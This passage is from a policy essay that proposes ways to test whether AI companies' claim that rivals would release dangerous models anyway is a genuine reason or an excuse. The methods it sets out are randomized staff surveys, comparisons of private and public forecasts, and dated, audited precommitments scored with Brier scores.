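Companies' positions are easy to collect because letters, testimony and lobbying filings are mostly public. Learning what lobbyists ask for in private would take leaks or interviews with legislative staff. The best evidence that replacement is not just an excuse would be a company supporting a bill that would burden it and bind the rivals it has named. The company would need to support the bill before it looked certain to pass and continue as amendments made it stricter.

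### Asking staff and executives

In a survey, researchers can vary the replacement probability and hold everything else fixed, which they can't do with a real release. They could describe a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, then tell each respondent that independent forecasters put the chance of a rival releasing an equally dangerous model within six months at 20%, 50% or 90%, with the figure chosen at random. Respondents would then say whether they would release the model and how long they would test it first.

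If more respondents favour release when the chance of replacement is 90% than when it is 20%, the replacement argument influences them, but it could be a reason or an excuse. A double standard would better distinguish the two. In Exley's experiments, people gave the same risk more weight when doing so let them keep money. Researchers could look for a similar pattern by asking half of the respondents about their own company and half about a competitor. Suppose people on average accept a release by their own company once the chance of replacement reaches 60%, but demand 85% from a competitor. If the survey describes the two models as equally dangerous and equally useful, the 25-point gap is evidence that respondents use replacement as an excuse. Otherwise, they might trust their own company more, which is the "better us than them" argument.

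The rival's behaviour should not suggest that releasing is normal. Ziegler and colleagues could not rule out this effect in their belief experiment. One version of the survey could describe thieves who have already stolen a copy of the model and are about to publish it. The harm would then happen anyway, but respondents would have no respectable competitor to imitate.

Information can also have an effect without serving as an excuse. In the other experiment in Holzmann's dissertation, telling people that someone else would buy the product had no detectable effect beyond that of giving them information without the excuse. A survey of AI staff would need a similar comparison group that receives facts about the rival without any suggestion that those facts justify anything.

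If about half of staff would release the model, a survey would need about 250 people per group, or 500 for a simple comparison, to detect a difference as large as the 12.6 points between the mouse groups. More than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so researchers can reach 500, although people who sign petitions may not be typical. The survey could cost tens of thousands of dollars, depending mainly on how much researchers pay respondents.

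The method fails for chief executives because there are too few of them for randomisation to balance the groups, and because they all know how their answers would look in a newspaper. Anonymity would help with staff, but a dozen executives could hardly be anonymous.

If respondents applied the same threshold to their own company as to competitors, and a larger bonus for release did not change their answers, that would count against replacement being an excuse. The answers would still be about a hypothetical model, and survey respondents do not decide when their companies release a real one.

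### Comparing private documents with public claims

The emails in Musk's lawsuit show that company leaders make the replacement argument in private as well as in public. The next step would be to compare their public and internal estimates of how far away rivals are. If a company tells Congress that its rivals are weeks away while its own analysts estimate nine months, it is either misleading Congress or ignoring its analysts.

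Researchers would want every internal forecast of rivals' progress made before a decision to release, with its date and the forecaster's name. A forecast by someone with no stake in the release deserves more weight than one in a slide made to argue for it. To limit bias, two readers who are not shown the developer's public statements could independently record each estimate and every reason given for going ahead. If staff mention revenue in most of the private discussions but mention rivals mainly in drafts of the press release, that would support the view that replacement is an excuse.

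Courts and regulators can demand such documents, but outside researchers usually see only what a lawsuit or a leak makes public. Opposing lawyers choose exhibits to help their clients, so the best-known emails may be the least typical. Executives who expect a lawsuit also write more carefully, or phone instead. Leaks have similar problems. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that a draft AI bill of Anthropic's leaked in October 2026. Such a draft shows what a company would like the law to require, but not how likely it thinks its rivals are to replace it.

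An easier comparison is between what a company publishes about its safety tests and what external evaluators found. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI published agreed excerpts from evaluators' reports and had the final say over its system cards. Where evaluators publish their full reports, anyone can check whether the company left out the worst findings. This would test how candid the company is about danger, but not how candid it is about its rivals.

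Anyone with enough time can read the documents that are already public. Getting new ones could take years and millions of dollars in legal fees, so only a government or a well-funded plaintiff could realistically do it. Replacement would look less like an excuse if the company's private estimates of r matched its public ones, were made before the decision, and had led the company to hold back when they were low.

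### Recording in advance what would make a company stop

A company could remove much of the doubt about its motives by writing down, before it finishes a model, what would make it hold back. It would record its estimate of the chance that a rival will release an equally dangerous model within a stated period, and the evidence that would change its decision. An auditor would keep a dated copy, so the company could revise the record but not hide the earlier version. A number and a date would leave less room for later interpretation than the "clear evidence" that Anthropic's policy requires.

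annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a way to make such a record checkable. A developer would send an auditor a hash of each new version of a model before using it internally for anything other than safety tests. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the model's weights would produce a different one. The auditor could therefore confirm later which version the developer had on a given date without ever seeing the weights. The developer would then have to wait a fixed number of days, at first 10 and eventually perhaps 90. The dates would also give researchers an accurate measure of testing time, which system cards do not provide.

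Researchers could score the forecasts. Suppose a company says ten times that there is a 90% chance of a rival releasing a comparable model within six months, and a rival does so five times. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between each forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0. The company's score is

0.5 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.41.

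A forecaster who said 50% every time would get a Brier score of 0.25, and lower scores are better. If the company's forecasting errors nearly always made release look more acceptable, and outside forecasters with the same information did not make the same errors, that would suggest replacement is an excuse.

But these scores cannot measure r directly. When the company releases its model, observers cannot see what the rival would have done if the company had held back. They can see that only when the company does hold back, so a developer that never holds back can never show that its estimate of r was right.

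The auditor also has to be independent. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluator METR, told Axios that testers depend on voluntary access and "have to stay on their good side". Pielemeier and colleagues note that Anthropic itself has proposed assigning assessors to companies at random, which would stop developers from choosing lenient ones. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Those auditors could also hold the sealed records at little extra cost, if the companies or the government asked them to.

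A company can easily record in advance when it would delay a release, but keeping that commitment may be very expensive. If a company wrote "we will wait if no rival is within six months of this ability", found that no rival was, and then waited, that would be better evidence than any statement or survey answer that replacement was not just an excuse. If it released the model anyway and cited a new reason, outsiders could read the original condition and judge whether the company could have foreseen that reason.
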